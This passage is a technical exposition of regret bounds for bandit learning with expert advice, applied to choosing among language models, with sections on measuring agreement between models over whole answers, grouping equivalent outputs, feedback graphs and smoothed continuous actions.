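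The candidates' expected losses then differ by 2ΔH². The evidence that separates either world from a neutral one, measured by the KL divergence, grows by at most about 4.6Δ²H² per round. If Δ is a small enough multiple of 1/√(H²T), the learner therefore cannot identify the world reliably, and its regret is of order ΔH²T, which is of order √(H²T). Since C is at most 2H², the regret is at least of order √(CT).

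For two candidates, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor of about 50. In the example, where C is 0.02, EXP4's bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 1,500 rounds, while the lower bound shows only that no learner can guarantee less than 0.0002.

When each of N candidates gives its own favourite output with probability ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random, the lower bound on regret is ε√(NT)/18 once T is at least about 0.87N. Here C = ε²(N − 1), so the bound is again of order √(CT).

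In the proof, one output is better than the others by Δ. When the candidates are nearly uniform, the learner sees that output about once in N rounds, whichever candidate it follows. As in the coin example, it may fail to identify the better output if Δ is about √(N/T). Following the wrong candidate then adds only εΔ to the regret per round, for a total of ε√(NT).

For any capacity C from 0 to N − 1, some choice of ε gives a set of candidates that forces regret of order √(CT), so no bound that depends only on C and T can have a lower order. EXP4's bound has an extra factor of √(ln N), which is about 2.6 for 1,000 candidates. The Tsallis algorithm removes most of this factor when C is close to N, but the gap remains when C is below 1, the case of most interest when candidates nearly agree.

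Eldowa and colleagues divide the K outputs into M sections of equal size. Each candidate selects one output from every section, then chooses among these M outputs with equal probability. The candidate set contains every such policy. In effect, the learner plays M bandit games at once but sees the result of only one, chosen at random, in each round.

The regret is at least √(KT)/18 if T is at least about 0.87K. Since C = K/M − 1 and N = (K/M)^M, this is of order

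√( CT ln N / ln(C + 1) ).

With 1,000 outputs in 500 sections of two, C is only 1 but there are 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates. The true regret is of order √(1,000T), about 32 times the √T expected from capacity alone. So the ln N in EXP4's bound is not just a weakness of its proof. The remaining gap between the bounds is √(ln(C + 1)), which is negligible when C is small.

Nobody has shown that capacity gives the right order for every set of candidates. The second family shows that a hard set exists at each level of capacity, but another set with the same capacity might be easier. Similarly, *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2023) reports that its algorithm is optimal for the grouped arms from the restricted-advice proof when the groups are equal in size, but that another algorithm can beat it when they are not.

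### When the learner sees only averages

All three results assume that the learner sees an individual output and its loss. If it sees only the chosen candidate's average loss, regret for the candidates with favourites stays of order √(NT) in long runs, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever ε is. Eldowa and colleagues' proof shows how an adversary can force this regret.

In each round of their construction, all outputs share a random shift Z, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On top of this, one output is better than the rest by Δ. After a suitable adjustment of the baseline, the learner observes

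1/2 + Z, or 1/2 − εΔ + Z if it chose the best candidate.

Averaging over outputs leaves the shared shift in place, though it would mostly cancel independent noise. Prompts can cause such shifts in an overseer's scores, since a hard prompt may lower the score of every answer.

The learner can try each candidate only about T/N times, so the adversary can set εΔ to about σ√(N/T) without being detected, and regret is of order σ√(NT). This regret doesn't depend on the similarity parameter ε, because when the candidates become more alike, the adversary can keep εΔ the same by widening the gap Δ between the outputs. With sampled outputs the adversary can't do this, because the learner would notice the wider gap directly.

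Losses must lie between 0 and 1, so Δ cannot grow forever, and the argument needs a long enough run. Normal noise can also push losses outside this range, and cutting it off adds a logarithm to the final result. For T ≥ N/(8ε²), some sequence of losses forces regret of at least

√(NT) / (64 √(2 ln(16T))).

With 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.0001, the theorem applies when there are at least 12.5 billion rounds. At 12.5 billion rounds, regret is at least about 7,700 if the learner sees averages, while EXP4's regret is at most about 3,100 if it sees outputs. As ε goes to zero and the runs get longer, the ratio of the first bound to the second grows without limit.

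In shorter runs, similarity still helps with average feedback, because a learner that follows one candidate throughout has regret of at most εT. For 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.01, this is below √(NT) until ten million rounds. In this example, an overseer with a few thousand judgements would gain little in guaranteed regret from seeing individual outputs, because the capacity bound falls below εT only at about 75,000 rounds.

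Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, found related limits for ordinary bandits. Regret cannot shrink in proportion to the range of the losses within a round, and having the same arm be best in every round does not reduce the worst-case regret. Both improvements are possible under full information.

To use the agreement-based bounds, an overseer of language models needs each judged answer's score and its probability under every candidate. This rules out models whose interfaces return text without probabilities. The probability is also harder to compute for models that reason before they answer, because it is a sum over all the reasoning that might have led to the answer. Treating the reasoning and answer as one output makes the probability computable, but models that give the same answer after different reasoning then count as disagreeing.

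Calculating these probabilities for every candidate may take a lot of computation, and Kale bounds the worst-case regret of consulting fewer. With 10 outputs and 1,000 candidates, consulting only 100 candidates per round raises his upper bound by a factor of about 2.6. His lower bound shows that some increase of this kind is unavoidable.

### When exactly one answer is right

The number of outputs can also disappear from the leading term for a reason unrelated to agreement. In multiclass classification, a learner assigns one of K labels to each example, and under bandit feedback it finds out only whether its label was right. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) shows that hiding the correct label raises the error rate by at most a factor of order √K, up to logarithms, when no candidate is perfect. But the paper's matching lower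 bound requires examples that can have many correct labels.

Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, settled the case where exactly one label is right. For deterministic candidates, the minimax regret is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

N + √T and √(KT ln N).

The first expression is smaller when N is well below √(KT). It does not depend on K, and the part that grows with T is the same as under full information. However, it also includes a term that does not grow with T but is proportional to the number of candidates, whereas earlier bounds included only the logarithm of that number.

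The algorithm relies on all wrong labels having the same loss. Subtracting 1 from every loss leaves regret unchanged and gives the right label a loss of −1 and every other label a loss of 0. The average squared loss estimate, which EXP4's proof bounds by K, is then at most 1.

The difficulty is that negative losses behave like rewards, so one lucky draw can again hand almost all the weight to a candidate that had very little. Uniform exploration would prevent this but would itself add regret of order √(KT). Erez and colleagues instead add a penalty, −16 Σᵢ ln wᵢ, to the quantity that the algorithm minimises when it sets its weights. The penalty rises steeply as any weight approaches zero, and it keeps weights from more than doubling in one round. There is one such term per candidate, which is where N enters the bound. With the constants from the proof, regret is at most about

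16N ln(NT) + 2√(T ln N).

With ten candidates, this bound becomes smaller than the bound for treating each candidate as an arm only after about 420,000 rounds. When the candidate set contains every setting of a network's parameters, a term proportional to the number of candidates, N, makes the bound too large to be useful.

The result extends to problems with a few correct labels: if at most s are correct, √(sT) replaces √T. This could suit multiple-choice questions or problems with a single numerical answer. It suits whole written answers much less, because a correct answer can usually be worded in an enormous number of ways.

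The lower bound comes from a problem in which the learner must find the one label that beats a safe default. Suppose there are 100 possible prompts, a default label that is right a third of the time on any prompt, and 100 other labels. On one secret prompt, one secret label is right two thirds of the time. Each candidate gives the default on every prompt except one, where it gives one of the other labels. There are 10,000 candidates, one for each combination of prompt and non-default label.

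Over a million rounds, the secret prompt comes up about 10,000 times. A learner that always gives the default loses a third of a point each time, or about 3,300 in total. A learner that searches for the secret has up to 10,000 combinations to try, and nearly every attempt gives up the default's one-in-three chance of being right. Either way, regret is of order √(KT), which is 10,000. (The full proof also gives the other labels a small chance of being right, so that every example has exactly one correct label.)

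Any two of these candidates agree on at least 98 of the 100 prompts, and on any given prompt 99% of them give the default. Yet S is 101 in every round, because each of the other labels comes from one candidate. Average regret is low only because the candidates rarely differ, and learning from a million rounds of feedback does hardly better than ignoring it. Exploration can therefore be hard even when every pair of candidates agrees on most prompts, if the few disagreements are spread over many different outputs. Erez and colleagues suggest measuring this pattern by counting the prompts on which some candidates depart from a shared answer while matching it everywhere else. They leave open whether such a count could replace N in the upper bound.

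## How much do language models agree over a whole answer?

Two language models can agree almost perfectly on every next token and still give very different probabilities to complete answers, because small differences at each token add up over the length of the text. This matters for the regret bounds because they depend on S and C for complete answers.

### How overlap multiplies

For two candidates, C lies between H² and 2H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance. Expanding the square in the definition of H² gives

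H² = 1 − Σₐ √(π₁(a) π₂(a)).

The sum is the overlap of the two distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common.

Suppose an answer has L tokens and each model draws every token independently of the others. A model's probability for the answer is then a product of L token probabilities, so √(π₁π₂) is a product too. Summing it over all possible answers gives the same result as summing over the vocabulary at each position and multiplying the L sums. The overlap of the answers is therefore the product of the overlaps of the tokens. If the squared Hellinger distance is h at every position,

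H² for the answer = 1 − (1 − h)^L.

*Distribution free M-estimation* (2025) gives this formula along with Le Cam's inequalities, which place the total variation distance between H² and √(1 − (1 − H²)²). For two candidates that distance is S − 1, so the same calculation also limits S. Here are two cases at 1,000 tokens:

| h for each token | H² for the answer | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.93 | 1.63 to 1.93 |
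| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.01 to 1.14 |

These figures are a calculation from published inequalities, not measurements of real models.

Both token distances are small. If one model is split 50–50 between two tokens, a second model is split about 54.5–45.5 when h is 0.001 and about 50.45–49.55 when h is 0.00001. But when h is 0.001, C is at least 0.63 out of a maximum of 1. The main term of the capacity bound grows with √C, so it is at most a fifth smaller than for two models that never give the same answer. When h is 0.00001, it is smaller by a factor of at least seven.

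When h is small, (1 − h)^L is close to e^(−hL), so only the product hL matters. The capacity is small only if h, the disagreement per token, is well below 1/L. An h of 0.001 gives an H² of only about 0.01 in a ten-token answer. An h of 0.00001 gives about the same H² at 1,000 tokens, but almost 0.1 at 10,000 tokens.

Total variation distance has no such formula. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that the distances at single positions do not determine the distance between whole sequences, even approximately. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves an upper and a lower bound. The distance between sequences is at most the sum of the distances at each position, and at least a constant times the square root of the sum of their squares. With 1,000 equal distances, these bounds differ by a factor of about 30, ignoring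 the constant.

The distance between two models at each token doesn't determine how much their whole answers differ. Suppose the total variation distance is 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens. If one model is split 50–50 between two options at every token and the other is split 50.1–49.9, the distance over the whole answer is about 0.025. If one model always gives a particular token and the other gives it 99.9% of the time, the distance is 0.63.

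### When each token depends on the earlier ones

Language models choose each token based on the text so far, so h depends on that text. The product formula then gives upper and lower bounds on H². For a 1,000-token answer, H² is at most 0.01 if h never exceeds 0.00001 after any possible beginning, and at least 0.63 if h never falls below 0.001.

When h varies, we have to average it over beginnings of answers weighted by √(π₁π₂), which gives most weight to text that both models might write. An average over samples from only one model can be misleading. For example, a fine-tuned model may often open with a phrase that its base model almost never uses. Even if the two models agree on everything after that phrase, that agreement can't restore the overlap lost at the start.

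The KL divergence has a simpler rule. The KL divergence for the whole answer is the sum over positions of the average KL divergence for the next token, with each average taken over text that the first model writes. It is never less than 2H² if it is measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). So for two candidates,

C ≤ 2H² ≤ KL divergence of the whole answers.

An average KL divergence of 0.00002 nats per token is low enough to keep C below 0.02 for a 1,000-token answer. But a small C does not imply a small KL divergence, because the divergence is infinite if the first model writes something, however rarely, that the second never would.

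*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to study a related problem in training. Developers often generate answers with one piece of software and update the model with another. The two can give slightly different token probabilities even with the same weights, because they use different numerical precision and do the arithmetic differently. The training objective ignores part of this difference, and the classical bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the answer's length. With 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, that bound is 1,677, although the reward is never more than 1. By the sum rule, the capacity between two copies of one model could be as high as 0.41 under the same conditions.

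A single token can also matter more than all the rest. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, a tiny rounding difference can change which parts the token goes through. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001. That corresponds to an h of at least 0.65 for that token, slightly more than the total from 1,000 tokens with an h of 0.001 each.

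Li and colleagues' bounds depend on the largest token divergence that can occur after any text, however unlikely that text is. Li and colleagues prove that this maximum can be large even if the KL divergence for the whole answer is close to zero. A large difference after text that the models rarely produce affects a regret bound less, because it adds little to C.

Some training methods also limit how far a model may move from the version that generated its training answers. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) limits a measure of divergence averaged over the tokens of an answer, so that one threshold works at every length. An answer ten times as long may then have ten times as much total divergence, so a limit meant to keep C small would have to apply to the total. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cumulative limit on the divergence over the text so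 far, and is stricter about early tokens because changes there affect everything that follows.

### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, a model always picks its most probable next token, so each candidate produces exactly one string. S is then the number of distinct strings, and C is S − 1. If two models each write about 1,000 tokens, C is 0 when the strings are identical and 1 when even a single comma differs. Over many prompts, the average capacity of two greedy models is the share of prompts on which their strings differ.

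If two models had a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token at each position, independently of the other positions, they would produce identical 1,000-token answers on only 37% of prompts. The average capacity would be 0.63, as in the first case above. If ten models all write different answers, S is 10 and C is 9, the same as for ten separate arms.

Greedy decoding can also turn tiny differences into complete disagreement. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999, and another model reverses them. If the models sample, h is about 0.00000002. If they decode greedily, they choose different tokens every time.

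Even one model may give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, can change the order. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, an account of Thinking Machines' tests, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests. The responses matched for 102 tokens before they diverged.

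*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors also change greedy responses. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

This is a problem for EXP4's loss estimates, because a greedy candidate's probability for the judged string should be 0 or 1 but here depends on server load. Thinking Machines fixes this by making the arithmetic independent of batch size. Sampling with recorded probabilities would also make the algorithm less sensitive to small numerical errors, since they would usually change the probabilities only slightly.

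### Short outputs

S can't exceed the number of possible outputs, so it is small when there are few of them. If the output is a verdict of "approve" or "reject", S is at most 2 and C is at most 1, even with a billion candidates. For a choice among four options, S is at most 4 and C is at most 3. For a tool call that only picks one of 20 tools, S is at most 20. But if the call also contains a search query or a piece of code, the number of possible outputs is huge again, and S can be as large as the number of candidates.

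Differences between models also accumulate less over short outputs. If one model approves a request with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, C is 0.02. If they differed this much at each of 1,000 independent tokens, H² would be above 0.9999.

These limits apply only if the verdict is the whole output, because counting any reasoning before it would bring back the problem of length. If the candidates do reason first, the overseer can estimate each one's probability of approving by running it repeatedly on the same request. With 100 runs, the standard error is at most 0.05.

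### Similar meaning

The best-known measurements of agreement between models compare the meaning of their answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that users had asked a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability (top-p 0.9). The researchers used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

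For the 25 models covered in detail, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o at 0.81. Those two models shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case, and two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned how much these scores show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues had compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which average only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to the same question that express different ideas. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The lowest averages between models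 in the original study are therefore about what one would expect from answers with different ideas. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, which is some evidence of convergence. But there is no matched set of human answers to show how much of this convergence is peculiar to language models.

They also counted ideas directly. Fifteen models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote 50 metaphors about time, with the same temperature and top-p in most cases. A language model recorded what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, in 18.4%. (Some responses offered several metaphors.)

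We can't calculate S or C from either study, even for ideas instead of strings, because a share of the pooled answers doesn't show which model gave which answer. Suppose every model picks a river 80% of the time and a sculptor 20% of the time. All the candidates are identical, so S is 1. If 12 of the 15 models always pick a river and the other three always a sculptor, the pooled shares are the same, but S is 2. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model used the same mix of comparisons.

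Similarity scores for whole strings can overstate or understate how much models agree. Two greedy models that always paraphrase each other may score close to 1, but S is 2 unless the learner counts paraphrases as one output. Two copies of the same model sampling at a temperature of 1.0 will hardly ever write the same long essay, and their essays may express different ideas, but their capacity is zero because both copies give every essay the same probability.

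### Base models, fine-tuned versions and checkpoints

Studies that compare probabilities come closer to measuring the agreement that the bounds depend on. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) calculated the probabilities that many models give to the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public training set. They estimated the KL divergence between two models from how much the ratio of their probabilities varies from text to text. The texts are 972 bytes long on average, so multiplying the results by 972 gives an estimate for a text of average length.

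| Models compared | KL divergence, bits per byte | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 | 10 to 49 |
| A small Pythia model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 | about 97 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 389 |
| Model and its 8-bit compressed version | 0.44 | 428 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 | 924 |
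| Two models of any type | 2.2 | 2,139 |

The last four rows are medians. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

If the KL divergence were about 0.03 bits per text, the capacity would be at most 0.02. Even the closest checkpoints in the table have a KL divergence more than 300 times as large. H² can be small even when the KL divergence is large, so some of these pairs might have a smaller capacity than one would expect from the figures. But if the logarithm of the probability ratio follows a bell curve, H² is 1 − e^(−KL/4), with KL in nats. H² is then about 0.8 at 10 bits, and almost exactly 1 at the 389 bits for fine-tuned models.

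These texts are extracts from a training set, whereas an overseer would judge answers that the candidates write themselves. Candidates might agree more on their own answers. For example, fine-tuning for conversation can change how a model predicts web pages more than it changes the model's answers. Kishino and colleagues did not examine how their results depend on the type of text.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems whose answers a program can check. The trained versions wrote 32 answers to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At every token of these answers, Meng and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions. This divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and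 never exceeds 0.69 nats.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a version trained with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, which restricts changes less. The divergence tended to be larger at the beginning of answers and, to a lesser extent, at the end. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, changed the distributions at many more positions.

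If the models agree at 98% of positions, they may still differ at 20 positions in a 1,000-token answer. Meng and colleagues count a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1 as high, which implies an h of at least 0.07. If the tokens were independent, ten positions with high divergence would raise H² for the answer above 0.5, even if the models agreed perfectly at the other 990.

The few positions that change also affect the quality of the answers. Meng and colleagues had the base model write each answer, but used the next token from the SimpleRL-trained version wherever the two diverged enough. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9%, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to more than 25%, matching the trained model. In the reverse experiment, they put about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers, which removed the whole improvement. The substituted tokens were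 mostly plausible and often looked interchangeable with the originals to a reader.

These accuracy figures give a rough check on S that doesn't assume independent tokens. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A correct answer is one such event, so on each problem the distance is at least the difference in their chances of solving it. The average distance over the problems is then at least the difference in average accuracy.

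| Compared with the base model (8.2% correct) | Accuracy | Average S is at least | Average C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL version | 25.5% | 1.17 | 0.03 |
| DAPO version | 44.8% | 1.37 | 0.13 |

The last column uses the fact that C is at least the square of the total variation distance. The true values may be much higher, since two models can write different solutions and still be right equally often. The limits on S and C would be the same if the output were only the final number, because that number alone decides whether an answer is correct. The limits are also specific to hard mathematics problems, where this training was meant to change the results.

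Checkpoints from a single training run start out closer together. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller model's divergence from its base model grew steadily during DAPO training, mostly at a small share of positions. A capacity-based bound should therefore suit neighbouring checkpoints better than the first and last, although, judging by the Pythia figures, even neighbours can be far apart over a whole text.

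### Agreement as an acceptance rate

Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, provides another measure of agreement based on probabilities. A draft model that takes less compute proposes tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one so that the final text follows the main model's own distribution. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) notes that the expected acceptance rate for a token equals the probability shared by the two models' distributions. This is 1 minus their total variation distance, or 2 − S for a single token.

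Even an acceptance rate of 90% means a total variation distance of 0.1, and so an h of at least 0.005. Over 1,000 independent tokens with that rate, H² is at least 0.99. To keep H² down to 0.01, the acceptance rate would have to be above 99.5% even if the models differed in the most favourable way, and 99.999% in the least favourable case.

*SPEC-RL* (2025) applies the method to checkpoints. During reinforcement learning, each pass through the training data repeats the same prompts. The current model checks its answer from an earlier pass token by token, keeps everything before the first rejection and rewrites the rest. *SPEC-RL* relaxes the exact acceptance rule, which was "overly strict in practice", to reuse more text. *BubbleSpec* (2026) points out that a pass can take hundreds or thousands of training steps, during which the model may change drastically, making its old answers less useful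 as drafts.

Under the exact rule, the share of old answers accepted in full would give an upper limit on S. The rule accepts a token with probability 1 if the new model gives it at least as high a probability as the old model did, and otherwise with probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one. The chance of accepting every token is never more than the chance of accepting the answer if the same rule were applied once to the whole answer. So if 90% of old answers were accepted in full, the average S for the two checkpoints would be at most 1.1. The relaxed rule does not give this limit, because it accepts tokens that the exact rule would reject.

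### Estimating the capacity directly

None of these studies reports S or C for a set of language models. For two models whose probabilities are available, though, C is not hard to estimate. Choose one of the models at random, let it write an answer, calculate the probability of that answer under both models, and record

((π₁ − π₂) / (π₁ + π₂))².

The average of this quantity over many answers to a prompt is I(w) at equal weights. Eldowa and colleagues' inequalities for two policies imply that C is between one and two times this average. Each recorded value lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 unjudged answers give a standard error below 0.02. One answer to each of 1,000 different prompts would estimate the average capacity over prompts just as well.

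The formula depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities of an answer. The recorded value is about 0.01 when they differ by 0.2 and about 0.97 when they differ by 5. Over a 1,000-token answer, a difference of 5 averages only 0.005 per token.

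## Can agreement be built into the candidate set?

Language models that nearly agree on every token can still behave like unrelated candidates over long answers. But the overseer decides what counts as an output and which candidates to admit, and both choices affect S and C. To increase agreement, the overseer can merge equivalent answers, smooth the candidates' output distributions, or keep every candidate close to a reference model.

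### Merging outputs that deserve the same loss

Suppose two answers to a mathematics problem reach the same number by different methods, and the overseer cares only about the number. Both answers should get the same loss, so the learner can group them and treat the group as one output. A group might contain all answers with the same final result, all commands with the same effect, or all replies with the same meaning. A candidate's probability for a group G, πᵢ(G), is the sum of its probabilities for the answers in G.

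EXP4 needs only one change. After drawing an answer from group G and seeing its loss ℓ, the learner gives candidate i the estimate

ŷᵢ = πᵢ(G) ℓ / p(G).

A candidate now shares the credit or blame for an answer that it would have worded differently.

Merging cannot raise S, because the largest of several sums is at most the sum of the largest terms. It cannot raise the capacity C either. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

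πᵢ(G)² / p(G) ≤ Σ πᵢ(a)² / p(a), where the sum runs over the answers a in G.

Averaging over candidates and summing over groups shows that I(w) is no larger for groups than for single answers. This holds for all weights w, so it also holds for C, the maximum of I(w) over w. In terms of the communication channel, an observer who sees only the answer's group cannot learn more about which candidate produced the answer than one who sees the answer itself.

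Here is an example with two candidates that mostly agree on a city but word their answers differently.

| | "Paris" | "It is Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With three separate outputs, S is 1.4 and C is about 0.17. Merging the first two outputs gives one candidate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.8 and 0.2, so S falls to 1.1 and C to 0.02.

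For a language model, πᵢ(G) is a sum over an enormous number of strings, so the learner has to estimate it from samples. There is also a method that needs no probabilities:

1. Every candidate writes one answer to the prompt.
2. The learner sorts these answers into groups.
3. It picks a candidate by weight, and the overseer judges that candidate's answer.
4. The learner divides the loss by the total weight of the candidates whose answers fell in the same group, and assigns the result to each of them.

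This is EXP4 with each candidate treated as deterministic for the round. On average, a sampled answer has the same loss as the candidate that wrote it, so the bound still applies, with the expected number of distinct groups in place of S. The method works for models whose interfaces return only text, but every candidate must answer every prompt, and random variation counts as disagreement. If ten identical models each give one final answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, S is 1, but their samples fall into 1.9 groups on average.

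### When losses within a group differ

Answers with the same meaning may still deserve slightly different losses, for example because one is clearer. Suppose losses within a group differ by at most ε. The weighted average of the estimates still equals the loss the learner incurred, so the learner's own total is exact. The error is in the estimate for the best candidate. On average, the learner assigns that candidate the loss of a typical answer in the group instead of the loss of its own answers, and these differ by at most ε. If S is at most S_G for the groups in every round, then

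Regret ≤ √(2 S_G T ln N) + εT.

A better proof would not remove the second term. Suppose two candidates always give answers in the same group, and one candidate's loss is always ε lower. Their estimates are identical in every round, so their weights remain equal and the learner's average regret stays at ε/2.

Grouping increases the regret only if the best candidate's answers are better than the other answers in their groups. It is therefore most dangerous when the candidates differ mainly in something it ignores. If candidates reach the same conclusions but some cite invented sources, a learner that groups answers by conclusion can't learn to avoid the ones that do.

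Finer groups lower ε but raise S_G. For ten models that always give different answers, the bound on average regret without grouping falls to 0.1 after about 4,600 judged answers. If grouping brings S_G down to 2 and ε is zero, about 920 are enough. If ε is 0.05, it uses up half of the permitted regret, and the learner needs about 3,700. Once ε exceeds about 0.055, the ungrouped bound reaches 0.1 with fewer answers.

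### Feedback graphs

Grouping requires similarity to be transitive, so if A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A must belong with C. Feedback graphs, which Mannor and Shamir introduced, drop this requirement. Each output is a point in a graph, and an arrow from one output to another means that producing the first also reveals the loss of the second. The graph has every possible arrow under full information and none under ordinary bandit feedback.

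If all arrows go both ways, regret depends on the independence number α, the size of the largest set of outputs in which none reveals another's loss. When the graph consists of separate groups, α is the number of groups. *From Bandits to Experts* analyses an algorithm called Exp3-SET, which keeps a weight on each output and divides every loss it observes by the probability of observing it. That probability is the total weight of the outputs that would have revealed the loss. The variance term in the proof is then at most α, and

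Regret ≤ √(2 ln K · Σₜ αₜ).

The algorithm needs no added exploration and does not have to see the graph until after it has chosen.

This bound compares the learner with the best fixed output, which is of little use when every prompt needs a different answer. But the points of the graph can be candidates instead. If the graph connects two deterministic candidates whenever they give the same answer, Exp3-SET becomes EXP4, αₜ becomes the number of distinct answers in the round, and ln N replaces ln K, which gives the bound based on S. The graph can also connect candidates with different answers when judging one answer reveals the loss of the other. If the learner only assumes that connected candidates have losses within ε of each other, the penalty can reach 2ε per round, because its estimate of its own loss may be wrong too.

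With one-way arrows, the bound for Exp3-SET depends on the size of the largest part of the graph that contains no cycles, which can be much larger than α. *From Bandits to Experts* gives the example of driving a route between two cities, which reveals the loss of every shorter route along the way but not the reverse. Similarly, an overseer who marks each step of a long plan learns how to score a plan of only the first few steps. A second algorithm, Exp3-DOM, restores the dependence on α up to logarithmic factors. It explores a small set of outputs that together reveal all the others, so it needs the graph before choosing.

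Some one-way graphs are easy even without this exploration. If each arrow is present with probability r, the bound for Exp3-SET depends on at most 1/r outputs. For example, when r = 0.1, a problem with ten thousand outputs is about as hard as one with ten.

For a fixed graph, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(αT) once T is of order α³ or more. In shorter runs, a learner may do better by sometimes producing a bad but informative output. For example, it might respond to a prompt by asking the overseer for a worked solution, which doesn't help the user but lets the learner score every other answer. If the other 100 answers reveal nothing about each other, α is 100. Over 100,000 rounds, √(αT) is about 3,200, while a learner that asks for solutions on the order of T^(2/3) times has regret of about 2,200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

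### Competing with blurred candidates

Some decisions, such as setting a price or a dose, have infinitely many possible outputs. Two deterministic candidates that choose 0.500 and 0.501 count as disagreeing completely. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by changing the benchmark. It replaces each candidate's action a with one drawn uniformly between a − h and a + h, where h is the bandwidth, and measures regret against the best of these smoothed candidates.

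For actions between 0 and 1, a blurred candidate's probability density is at most 1/h. (It is 1/(2h) in the middle of the interval, but an action at either end has room on only one side.) This maximum density is the kernel complexity κ, and the bound is

Regret ≤ √(2κT ln N).

The algorithm is EXP4 with densities in place of probabilities. In the proof, κ replaces one of the two factors πᵢ(a) in the variance term, where McMahan and Streeter used m(a). Eldowa and colleagues note that κ is an upper bound on the continuous version of S. The regret bound assumes nothing about how losses vary with the action, and its order is the best possible for a fixed h.

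The learner gives up any advantage that depends on choosing an action more precisely than the bandwidth allows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that is 0.25 at the action 0.5 and rises by 1.5 for each unit of distance from it, except at one secret point, where it is 0.1. No learner can find that point in a finite number of tries. With h = 0.05, the best blurred candidate is centred on 0.5 and has an average loss of about 0.29. A learner with no regret against this benchmark may lose 0.19 per round more than a candidate that always plays the secret point.

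The loss from blurring is smaller if nearby actions have similar losses. If losses change by at most L times the distance between actions, blurring adds at most Lh to a candidate's loss, and regret against the original candidates is at most

LhT + √(2T ln N / h).

(The paper prints its version of the second term without the square root.) With L = 1, 1,000 candidates and 100,000 rounds, the best bandwidth is about 0.033, which gives a bound of 0.098 per round. One third of that comes from blurring and the rest from learning. The bound now shrinks only as T^(−1/3), the best possible rate under this assumption.

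Regret is higher when the right bandwidth h is unknown. Krishnamurthy and colleagues run several copies of EXP4 with different bandwidths under a master algorithm that shifts weight between them. One setting of the master guarantees regret of order (√T)/h for every h at once, compared with √(T/h) when h is known in advance. At h = 0.01, the first bound is ten times the second. Their lower bound shows that this increase is unavoidable. A learner with low regret at a wide bandwidth has to spend most of its time in the broad region that looks good, so it can't explore enough to find a better, narrower one.

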